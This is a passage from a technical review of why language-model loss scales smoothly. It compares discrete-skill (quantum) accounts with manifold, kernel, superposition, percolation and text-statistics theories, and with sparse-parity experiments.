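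They found four mechanisms. Some attention heads attend to the subject and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", whatever the question. One such head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads attend to the relation, "is in the country of", and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the layers between the attention layers also promote countries in general. Most of these mechanisms cannot produce the answer alone, but they all promote "Italy", so it gets the highest combined score.

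Contributions that add in the logits don't add exactly in the loss. In an invented version with 50,000 tokens, all starting with equal logits, the subject mechanism raises the logits of ten words by 10 and the relation mechanism raises those of a hundred countries by 10, with only "Italy" in both groups. The loss on "Italy" starts at 10.8 nats. The subject mechanism alone lowers it to 2.5, the relation mechanism alone to 4.6, and the two together almost to zero. The separate savings of 8.3 and 6.2 nats add up to more than the joint saving of 10.8, so the mechanisms are partly redundant. Each still helps when the other is present, and the curve would have two visible steps.

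The top answer may behave differently from the loss. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds one point for "true" if the number is even and one if it is divisible by 3, against a fixed 1.5 points for "false". On the number 12, the loss is 1.70 nats with neither skill, 0.97 with one and 0.47 with both. The skills are roughly additive for the loss because each lowers it by a similar amount, but the top answer is correct only with both, so exact-match scoring gives no credit for one skill alone.

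The study used a small, hand-written set of facts and a model that had finished training. It shows that several mechanisms can contribute to predicting one token. The smoothing argument also depends on the model acquiring those mechanisms at different times, and the study has no data on that.

### Arora and Goyal's skill graph

The most developed theory of text that needs several skills at once is Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They work in the opposite direction to Michaud and colleagues, taking the scaling law as given and asking what a fall in loss implies about skills.

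The theory models language as a network with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other, each from a paragraph to a few pages long. A link means that understanding the piece requires the skill. Each piece is linked to $k$ skills, drawn independently at random, and an unknown process turns those skills into text. In one example, a sentence by Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand a causal claim and know something about councils and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would need quite different knowledge, which is why the theory draws the skills at random.

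To connect the network with the loss, Arora and Goyal imagine adding multiple-choice questions to each piece at test time. If a human reader is certain who feared violence and the model gives each of two answers a probability of 1/2, the model's loss on the question is 0.69 nats, all of it reducible. Their crucial assumption is that the average loss on such questions tracks the reducible loss on ordinary text to within a factor of about 1.1. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions from pieces that need that skill. Competence can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a quantum is either present or absent.

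A model with an average question loss of $\delta$ can make serious mistakes, meaning a loss of at least one half, on no more than a share $\theta = 2\delta$ of the pieces. It is tempting to conclude that the error rate on each skill is also about $\theta$. That doesn't follow, because the mistakes might all fall on pieces that share a few unlucky skills. Arora and Goyal deal with this by proving that, in a random network, no set of mistakes can be concentrated on too many skills at once. For the simplest case, with all skills and pieces equally common and far more pieces than skills, their condition can be written as

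$$k\theta\, D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha) > H(\theta)$$

where $H(\theta) = -\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$ and $D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. The right side measures how many ways there are to choose the mistaken pieces. The left side measures how unlikely it is that any one choice hits a share $\alpha$ of the skills $\beta$ times as often as chance would. When the condition holds, at least $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$.

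Suppose the model makes mistakes on a tenth of the pieces, and set $\alpha = 0.2$. With four skills per piece, the condition guarantees that at least four fifths of the skills have an error rate below about 40 per cent. This bound falls to 31 per cent with eight skills per piece and 24 per cent with sixteen. Text that mixes more skills gives a better guarantee at the same loss because mistakes are harder to confine to a few skills.

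The argument extends to combinations of skills if we join the pieces of text in random pairs. Each double piece uses $2k$ random skills, which we can treat as $k$ random pairs of skills. A double piece counts as mistaken if either half is, so pairing roughly doubles the share of mistakes. Halving the loss brings the share back to $\theta$, so the same inequality then gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had before. Halving the loss again does the same for groups of four. The conjunctive formula above follows the same logic, since needing $m$ skills multiplies a small error by about $m$, and dividing the error by $m$ makes up for it.

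Arora and Goyal assume that a tenfold increase in scale halves the reducible loss. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, a suitably larger one trained on 10 trillion should then be good at most groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are $10^{32}$ ordered groups of eight, far more than the number of tokens in the training data. Their main result is that the model must therefore handle combinations absent from that data.

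The theory gives only limited support to the argument about smooth curves. It assumes that the aggregate loss falls smoothly, so it cannot explain why. It also assumes that text calls on several skills at once, without measuring how many. Even if every paragraph needs eight skills, each token in it might depend on only one. By design, the theory does not specify how skills combine. It counts a mistake on a piece of text against all $k$ of its skills, even if only one caused it. This makes the guarantees conservative, but it also means that they hold whether or not the skills are additive.

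The independence assumption is also a simplification, since councils and permits appear in the same articles far more often than they would by chance. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or finance, but the draws within each cluster are still independent.

### When one skill must come first

A model may also need to learn some skills before it can learn others. In the Quantization Model, only a skill's frequency of use determines when it is learned, but Michaud and colleagues suggest in their discussion that a hierarchy of prerequisites might be more realistic.

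Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put this into a formula. The time needed to learn a skill, given what the network can already do, is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where $p$ is the skill's use frequency and $\kappa$ its difficulty given the skills already learned. A network that must compute $x^8$ may find it very hard to do directly, but easy once it can square a number, since three squarings do the job. Learning to square lowers $\kappa$ for the eighth power and leaves $p$ as it was. If a prerequisite is strictly necessary, the later skill cannot begin until the earlier one is complete, however often the text calls for it.

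When a network learns a component before the composite skill, it is hard to tell whether this is because the component is more frequent or because the composite depends on it. A component is used wherever the composite skill is, so it is at least as frequent and would tend to be learned first anyway. Separating the two explanations requires changing the training data, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) did in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Their networks had to compute the parity of 16 bits, which splits into four parities of 4 bits each. When the training data included examples of the four smaller problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the large one within 2 billion examples. When the data contained only the large problem, none of the 40 learned it, even though all 2 billion examples required it. The researchers describe the task as fairly contrived and note that many real tasks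 can be learned from narrow data.

A network may not need to learn the skills that an experimenter designed as prerequisites. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on hierarchical sparse parity, a toy task with built-in dependencies. When they made the composite problems more frequent relative to their components, the networks learned most of the composites directly, before the components.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how real language models learned 53 simple tasks and 38 chains built from them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. Across models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, the chains mostly reached a fixed accuracy after their components, and the order of tasks was similar from model to model (the average rank correlation was 0.81). This fits a hierarchy of skills, but simple conjunction would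 produce a similar pattern. If a model gets each of two steps right 80 per cent of the time, independently, it gets the chain right only 64 per cent of the time, so the chain reaches any given threshold later even if learning the steps doesn't help the model learn the chain. The similarity in task order between models also disappears when the threshold is a fraction of each model's best score on the task.

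Dependence between skills could make curves either smoother or more jagged. In a long chain of prerequisites, each skill can be learned only after the one before it, which spreads the learning times out. If many skills share a single prerequisite, none of them can be learned until it is, so their learning times would bunch together after that. This would sharpen the curves of any tokens that use several of those skills.

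### Can any curve count against it?

The explanation allows so many possibilities that it risks becoming impossible to refute. A sum of $m$ equal steps, placed freely, can match any loss curve that never rises to within $1/m$ of its total fall, so twenty hypothetical skills are enough to match any gradual decline to within 5 per cent. If a token's loss falls gradually, one can say that it is polygenic. If it falls suddenly, one can say that it is monogenic, that its skills are conjunctive, or that the model happened to learn them together. The hypothesis can therefore accommodate any curve on a single token that never rises, so no such curve is evidence for it.

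Michaud and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2023. They wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden quanta behind most tokens. In January 2026 Michaud returned to the problem and spoke of adding epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to make their model of the planets fit observations.

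The solution is to count a token's skills without looking at its loss curve. In toy tasks, the experimenter knows the number by construction. Liu, Sun and colleagues come close to this in real models because they fixed their tasks' components before measuring anything, though they don't claim that the model divides the work in the same way. For ordinary text, researchers have to count the skills by examining the model's internals, as in the study of factual recall. Michaud and colleagues' automatic method for finding quanta doesn't work here because it assigns each token to a single cluster, which assumes that every token is monogenic.

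A useful count would also have to establish how the skills combine. One could disable the mechanisms behind a token's prediction one at a time and then together. If they are additive, the separate increases in loss should sum to roughly the joint increase. If they are conjunctive, disabling any one should raise the loss as much as disabling all of them, and if they are redundant, disabling any one should hardly raise it. Other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one, however, which would make additive skills look redundant. The learning times should also be measured elsewhere, ideally on simpler tokens that need only one of the skills.

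The hypothesis would then make testable predictions. If a token draws on ten additive skills of similar weight, learned at well-separated times, its loss should fall in small drops, none much larger than a tenth of the total. Those drops should coincide with the learning times measured on the simpler tokens. The loss on a token counted as needing one skill should drop suddenly in every training run. If it declined gradually instead, researchers could not explain the decline by adding more skills.

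## Explanations of smooth scaling that need no sudden steps

Counting the skills behind each token takes a lot of work and may be unnecessary if something simpler produces the smooth curve. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, lists at least three explanations of scaling laws and describes the causes as poorly understood. Several more explanations have appeared since.

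Most of these theories concern the final loss of models that differ in size or in the amount of training data, and they explain little about what happens during a single training run. A theory can therefore contradict the idea that larger networks acquire each skill completely or not at all, and still be compatible with an induction head forming suddenly during training.

### Finer resolution on a manifold

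Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat prediction as fitting a smooth function. They assume a network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, where nearby points need similar predictions. The network divides this surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each, and more parameters allow the regions to be smaller.

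If the manifold has $d$ dimensions, covering it with regions of side $s$ takes about $s^{-d}$ of them, so $N \propto s^{-d}$. Networks of the common ReLU type fit a flat piece in each region, and a flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to $s^2$. The reducible loss grows as the square of the miss, whether one uses squared error or cross-entropy. Therefore

$$L - L_\infty \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}$$

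On a manifold of 11 dimensions, halving the side of the regions takes 2,048 times as many parameters and divides the reducible loss by 16. The formula also explains why scaling laws span so many orders of magnitude, because in high dimensions even a modest gain in resolution requires vastly more parameters.

The best evidence comes from training "student" networks of many sizes to reproduce the outputs of random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. Sharma and Kaplan estimated $d$ from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, without using the loss, and $4/\alpha$ was close to $d$. A small image classifier also fit the formula.

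The theory fits language much less well. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but the estimate from a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan count this as agreement because the theory only sets a lower limit of $4/d$ on the exponent, and functions with a simple structure can exceed it. Any exponent above 0.044 would have counted as agreement. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 implies only about 11 dimensions, which widens the gap.

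One experiment tested a simple kind of structure by adding up the outputs of three teacher networks with three inputs each. The student networks' measured dimension was about nine, but their loss fell as fast as it did for a single three-input teacher. The students had evidently learned the parts separately. If text also consists of many simpler parts, loss can fall fast even when the measured dimension is high, although such parts would be rather like skills.

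In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to data. With $D$ examples on the $d$-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, and the loss shrinks with it. In one experiment, merging the 100 categories of a photograph collection into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the pictures changed it considerably. For images, then, the exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the distinctions the network has to learn.

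If this theory were true of text, enlarging a network would improve nearly every prediction a little, and no token's prediction would improve only once the model reached a particular size. That contradicts the all-or-nothing skills of the Quantization Model. The theory does not rule out sudden changes within a training run, since it does not describe optimisation.

### A sum over modes

Kernel methods predict with a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. One can regroup the features into independent patterns, called modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which measures how much of the variation in the data the mode carries. Very wide neural networks behave like this in a limit where their internal features hardly change during training.

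Bahri and colleagues, who build on a 2020 analysis of kernel regression by Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, assume that the eigenvalues fall as $\lambda_i = i^{-(1+\alpha_K)}$. With $D$ examples the model can fit roughly the first $D$ modes, and the error is what remains in the others:

$$L(D) \propto \sum_{i>D} i^{-(1+\alpha_K)} \approx \frac{D^{-\alpha_K}}{\alpha_K}$$

This is the same sum as in the Quantization Model, with modes in place of quanta and eigenvalues in place of use frequencies. The theory also connects to the manifold account, because the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a $d$-dimensional manifold must fall at least as fast as a power law whose $\alpha_K$ is proportional to $1/d$.

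The kernel account and the Quantization Model make different, testable predictions about the scaling exponents. In the kernel account, a model with $P$ features can likewise fit about $P$ modes, so the exponents for parameters and data are equal. The Quantization Model predicts a lower exponent for data, so the corrected Chinchilla values favour the kernel account. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the equality on random features of handwritten digits, where they could measure the eigenvalues directly.

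These exponents apply to whichever resource is the bottleneck. Bahri and colleagues showed that the resource in surplus has an exponent of 1 almost regardless of the data, because adding more of it only reduces random variation around a limit. An exponent of 1 is therefore weak evidence about the structure of the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two kinds of exponent always occur together.

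Modes and quanta differ most in how they are learned. Under gradient descent, the weight on a mode approaches its target exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i$, with no plateau at the start. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the target takes a 22-fold increase in training time, whereas the logistic skill described earlier, starting from a thousandth of its final strength, needs less than a doubling of training time. Despite this difference, the total loss scales with the same exponent. By time $t$ the model has learned the modes up to an index of about $t^{1/(1+\alpha_K)}$, so the loss falls as $t^{-\alpha_K/(1+\alpha_K)}$, as Michaud and colleagues derive for training steps.

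In kernel theories, then, a model still learns things in order, but not suddenly. Taken literally, these theories rule out sudden learning, because a model with fixed features can't form new mechanisms. Induction heads show that real transformers don't always learn this way. Kernel theories could still describe much of what a language model learns between the times when new mechanisms form.

### Features that share dimensions

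A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this interference explains how the loss depends on model size. In their toy model, each input contains a few active features out of $n$, and feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions and is trained to recover it. An optimiser setting controls how much superposition the network uses.

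With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the $m$ most frequent features well and does not represent the rest. If $p_i$ falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, the loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues point out that this matches the Quantization Model. The loss did not follow a power law when the frequencies did not.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, however rare, and the loss comes from overlaps between the features' vectors. When many unit vectors share $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be much below $\sqrt{1/m}$, and a well-arranged set comes close to that limit. The loss depends on the squared overlap, so it is proportional to $1/m$. In 1,000 dimensions the squared overlap is about 0.001, and doubling the width halves it. In the simulations, this held whether the feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or in a straight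 line. The exponent rose only for steep power laws, to roughly $2(\alpha-1)$ once $\alpha$ exceeded 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this rule and partly explained it but did not derive it.

They then examined four families of language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The loss above a fitted floor fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grows as about the 2.5th power of width, so the corrected exponent for parameters implies an exponent of 0.88 for width.

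Liu and Gore add that the loss also falls in inverse proportion to depth, because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. If a model grows in width and depth together, $N \propto m^3$, which gives a parameter exponent of one third. They attribute a further exponent of one third, for training time, to softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. If they are right, the frequencies with which text requires each skill would affect only the coefficients of the power laws, so we could infer almost nothing about those frequencies from the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

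Skills overlap in text when several of them help to predict the same token, whereas features overlap in a network when they share dimensions, even if no token needs both. French spelling and Python indentation rarely bear on the same token, so sharing dimensions does little harm, since interference matters only when one of them is active. A network trained on text in which every token needed exactly one skill could still have heavy superposition. The toy model has a counterpart to the number of skills per token, which is the average number of features active at once. Raising it increased the loss in proportion and left the exponent unchanged.

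Strong superposition contradicts the Quantization Model's account of size. A wider network represents the same features as a narrower one, but more cleanly, so its predictions of every token should improve gradually with width. The evidence from language models is weaker on this point than it looks, because Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features. Every model has an output vector for every token, but a small model may not represent every rare skill, even imprecisely. Liu and colleagues also didn't study how features form during training.

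### Why small networks lose rare skills

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about size. Their toy network learns a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others, and each task has several features of decreasing strength. They prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the greatest utility, defined as the task's frequency times the feature's strength.

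Suppose that half of all examples come from a common task whose $j$-th feature has strength $1/j^2$, and that a rare task makes up 0.25 per cent of examples and has one feature of strength 1. The rare feature's utility is 0.0025. The common task's fourteenth feature has a slightly higher utility of 0.00255, and its fifteenth has a lower utility of 0.0022. A network of width 14 therefore learns only the common task's features, while a network of width 15 also learns the rare feature.

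Interference here means that training on one task undoes what the network learned from another. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task briefly but lost it as updates from common tasks resumed. Wide networks had already fitted the common tasks well, so those updates were weak, and the rare task's features remained until the next batch of that task. Huang and colleagues also trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and they showed less interference.

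This theory is consistent with discrete skills. Each feature has a threshold width, but a task that uses many features improves in small steps as the network widens. Additive overlap predicts the same pattern for a token that depends on many skills. The findings can also be consistent with strong superposition if networks of all sizes represent common features such as tokens, while only larger ones retain rare abilities. In that case, the two theories describe different parts of the loss.

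### Predicting the exponent from text itself

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data scaling from measurements of text alone, which none of the theories above does. In their theory, more training data lets a model use words further back in the text.

They measure two properties of a body of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, which they describe as $n^{-\beta}$. The second is how much a longer context helps predict the next token. Given the previous $n$ tokens, the gap between the uncertainty about the next token and its floor shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$.

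In a training set of $P$ tokens, random variation in the counts is of order $P^{-1/2}$. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this, so the greatest usable distance is where $n^{-\beta}$ equals $P^{-1/2}$:

$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss is the uncertainty that longer contexts would remove:

$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

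The researchers tested this on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a selection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | Measured $\gamma$ | Measured $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times the data should lengthen the usable context 3.7 times and remove about 35 per cent of the reducible loss. To check the exponents, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the first points of the lowest loss curve, adding one point at a time. On WikiText, the 95 per cent interval of the fitted exponent overlapped the predicted range even when the fit included all 8 points. On TinyStories, the two overlapped when the fit included up to 10 points, but not 11 or 12.

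A second, more demanding test uses the separate loss curves for each context length $n$. These curves look quite different, but they nearly coincided when Cagnetta and colleagues divided the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiplied the loss by $n^\gamma$. A whole family of curves is much less likely to agree by luck than a single slope is to match.

The theory is mildly circular because the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. However, different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The small scale of the experiments is a bigger limitation. Their usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, and the predicted exponents are far below Chinchilla's 0.37. Liu and Gore suggest that language statistics govern early training and that a steeper law applies later. An obvious test would be to measure $\gamma$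 and $\beta$ on a large model's training text and compare the prediction with the model's scaling law, but no one has done this yet.

This account doesn't involve sudden skills, but it doesn't rule them out. A context of length $n$ is of little use until the amount of data reaches a threshold proportional to $n^{2\beta}$. These thresholds resemble a sequence of skills learned at different times. The theory doesn't specify what the model learns at each threshold, which might be one general mechanism or thousands of separate facts.

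### Power laws without power-law data

Like the Quantization Model, several of these theories derive a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the data needs one. They built a random graph of 8,192 nodes in which every pair of nodes was equally likely to be linked, and each node had about 13 neighbours. A walker moved from node to node, choosing each neighbour with equal probability, and two-layer transformers learned to predict its next step. All nodes appeared about equally often in the walks, as did all links.

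The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fit was about 7 times smaller than that of an exponential fit for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. A power-law loss therefore does not require power-law data.

When features are equally common, the error of Hutter's lookup table falls exponentially, but each of its features has one fixed label. The walker's next step is random, so a learner has to estimate probabilities, and even plain counting leaves an error that shrinks as $1/D$. This is only part of the explanation, because the transformer's exponent is 0.75 rather than 1, and Barkeshli and colleagues don't settle why. They suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activity even when the data have none.

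They also trained two-layer transformers on data that came progressively closer to real text.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Sequences using only the frequencies of word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

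Word frequencies in the second row have a heavy tail, yet the parameter exponent is almost the same as on the random graph. The exponent drops by nearly half when predictions depend on more than the previous word. How a model has to use context seems to affect the exponent more here than how unequal the word frequencies are.

The exponents are sensitive to the training setup. On the same web text, a different way of scaling the learning rates and initial weights, together with a longer context and larger batches, gave a parameter exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.50. The random-graph results needed careful tuning, and fitting better than an exponential is only weak evidence for a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues consider it possible that perfect tuning at every model size would remove the power law in parameters, because small models often fail to learn what they could represent.

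The loss in the experiment declined gradually, which counts against a simple mechanism in which the network learns all of a node's links at once after seeing the node a fixed number of times. Under that mechanism, the network would learn nearly all the nodes at about the same time, and the loss would collapse over a short range of data. Barkeshli and colleagues report only total losses, so sudden steps whose timing depends on something other than frequency remain possible. The experiment counts more strongly against the manifold account, because the nodes are arbitrary symbols with no obvious smooth surface to interpolate.

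### A model with both regimes

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives both discrete skills and a manifold from one random process. Brill represents the possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions and links each pair of neighbouring points with probability $p$. A link means that the same function gives the right answer on both inputs, and a cluster of linked inputs is one subtask. Brill then uses percolation theory, the mathematics of such random clusters, to derive the structure of the data.

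Above a critical value of $p$, one giant cluster takes up most of the data, and the task amounts to learning a single function on a manifold, as Sharma and Kaplan assume. At the critical value, there are clusters of all sizes. In six or more dimensions, the $k$-th largest has a size proportional to $k^{-2}$, which makes the clusters a list of quanta with $a = 1$. Below the critical value, the list is similar but lacks the very largest clusters. Michaud and colleagues have to assume that use frequencies follow a power law, but here the power law arises from chance.

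Within a cluster the network still has to fit a function, and the loss falls as $n^{-c/D_c}$, where $n$ is the capacity or data devoted to the cluster, $D_c$ is its dimension (4 at the critical point) and $c$ depends on the type of model. The overall exponent is set by whichever is slower, learning new clusters or fitting the functions within them. If the functions are easy to fit, the number of clusters learned limits progress, and the exponents are $a$ for model size and $a/(a+1)$ for data. If they are hard to fit, both exponents are $c/D_c$. For model size, ReLU networks, with $c = 4$, are on the boundary between these two cases.

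The predicted exponent for data is 0.5, compared with 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, and Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still become more efficient. The predicted exponent for model size depends on how the theory's units of capacity are converted into parameters. It is 1 if each parameter counts as a unit, and 0.39 if capacity grows with the network's width. The second figure is close to the measured 0.35, but it corresponds to a loss inversely proportional to width, which strong superposition also predicts. The Chinchilla exponent therefore cannot distinguish a theory in which wider models learn more subtasks from one in which they represent the same features more cleanly.

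Brill's formulas worked well on simulated clusters. The learner was a form of nearest-neighbour regression that knew in advance which cluster each point belonged to, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show whether neural networks behave this way. The loss on a cluster stayed at the level of guessing until it contained typically about five training points, then declined as a power law with an exponent of one half. Removing 90 per cent of the loss took a hundred times as many points as the first improvement. If the skills in text are like these clusters, a discrete skill studied on its own will show a plateau and then a long decline, rather than the single sharp drop predicted by the Quantization Model.

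## Experiments on synthetic tasks with known skills

In a synthetic task, the experimenter chooses which skills exist, how often each is needed, and whether any input needs more than one. The experimenter can then vary one of these at a time and see how the loss curve changes.

### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the answer is 1 if a few fixed positions in a string of random bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The network must learn from examples which positions matter. Suppose they are the second, fifth and ninth of ten. In the string 0110100010, all three of those bits are ones, so the answer is 1. Changing the ninth bit makes the answer 0, while changing any of the other seven bits has no effect.

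A network that has found two of the three positions still can't do better than guess, because the third bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The parity of any wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the answer. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and only one lowers the loss.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this problem, from single neurons to transformers. Nearly all showed a long plateau at the level of guessing, followed by a rapid fall in error. Error fell steadily from the start only in two wide networks whose neurons raise their input to a power. So the plateau depends on the network as well as the task, even on a problem with no partial credit.

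### Five hundred parities in one task

Michaud and colleagues combined 500 of these problems into a single task, multitask sparse parity, to imitate data that requires many skills. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which three task bits are used to compute the parity. The frequency of the $i$-th most common subtask is proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, which corresponds to $a = 0.4$ in the Quantization Model. The most common subtask makes up 35 per cent of examples and the rarest about one in 17,000, so a typical training batch of 20,000 examples contains about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and one of the rarest.

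The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed at 0.69 nats, the level of guessing, and then dropped to nearly zero along a reversed S-curve. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. Michaud and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the width of the network or the size of the training set instead of the training time. Each subtask had a rough threshold of width or data below which networks failed to learn it. The results for width were noisier, possibly because the starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

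The exponents match the theory less well. With $a = 0.4$, the loss should fall with training steps as a power of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, partly because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time grew as $p^{-0.81}$ instead of $p^{-1}$, so a subtask one tenth as common took about 6.5 times as long, not ten times. The domino effect, in which progress on rare skills is delayed until common ones are learned, would reduce this factor below ten, and its strict form would reduce it to 5.2.

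However, a power of 0.81 raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably explains much of the remaining gap. If the list of subtasks were infinite, going from 10 learned subtasks to 100 would divide the remaining loss by about 2.5. With only 500 subtasks, it divides the loss by about 4.1, because there are no rarer subtasks beyond those 500 to add to the loss.

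Michaud and colleagues found other deviations when they varied $a$. The parameter exponent was lower than $a$ when $a$ was small and higher when $a$ was large, perhaps because width affects how easily a network learns as well as how much it can hold. The data exponent was well above the prediction for small $a$, although the number of subtasks learned grew about as predicted. They attribute this gap to recording the loss when the average test loss was lowest, which cut some runs off before the network had learned all the subtasks it could.

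The design rules out overlap because only one control bit is on at a time. Nam and colleagues state formally that no two skills in their version of the task apply to the same input, so the correlation between them is zero. The loss on any single input therefore still falls in one drop, and the experiment tests only whether averaging over examples can smooth the total loss.

Minniti and colleagues measured the strength of this averaging on a much shorter list of tasks. Their network learned 64 two-bit parities, with frequencies inversely proportional to rank. The average loss fell over a span 22.6 times as broad as the loss on the median task did. The network tended to learn frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats with new seeds or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77, so frequency was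 not the only influence on the order.

### Inputs that need more than one skill

Minniti and colleagues also built 32 tasks that each need two skills. One is reading a bit that only that task uses, and the other is computing a three-bit parity that eight tasks share. A NAND gate combines the two values, giving 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise.

Unlike with parity, learning just one part of this rule lowers the loss. A network that knows neither part can predict 1 with probability 3/4, because the answer is 1 three times out of four, and its loss is then 0.56 nats. A network that knows one part can be certain of the answer when that part is 0 but has only an even chance when it is 1, so its average loss is half of 0.69, or 0.35 nats. A network that knows both parts has zero loss.

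In the published run, the loss on one task followed these levels. The network learned the private bit by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.35 nats for more than 10,000 steps. It fell to zero around step 12,000, as the network learned the shared parity. Overlap can therefore make the loss on a single input fall in stages, which multitask sparse parity cannot show.

The evidence is limited to one run on one task, in which the loss fell in two steps, too few to form a gradual curve. If a NAND gate combined four parts instead of two, the loss would fall in four steps, but the last would still account for 37 per cent of the total drop. There is also some doubt about what the network learned. It first answered the highlighted task without error at training step 11,400, more than a thousand steps before the researchers' measure of the shared parity passed its threshold. Minniti and colleagues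 do not claim that the network internally computes the two parts they designed.

A different rule for combining skills removes even the two steps. In the compositional parity task that Michaud and colleagues introduced in their 2025 study of narrow AI, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the positions they select. Four subtasks of four bits each then make a composite problem of 16 bits. These skills are conjunctive, since a network that has learned only three of the four smaller parities does no better than chance on the composite problem. The composite loss should therefore fall in a single drop.

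The smaller parities matter a great deal for learning, since all 40 networks trained without them failed. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite problem, compared with 27 of 40 with two, and those 19 took much longer. But even the networks with one hidden layer learned it faster than networks that saw only the composite problem, so letting one layer build on another can't be the only way the smaller parities help.

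A network can also mix skills that are separate in the data. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parities, then deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on one family with a little retraining. The pruned networks often kept some ability on the other family too, though the amount varied greatly with the random seed. So even when the loss drops separately for each skill, the network may not keep those skills in separate parts.

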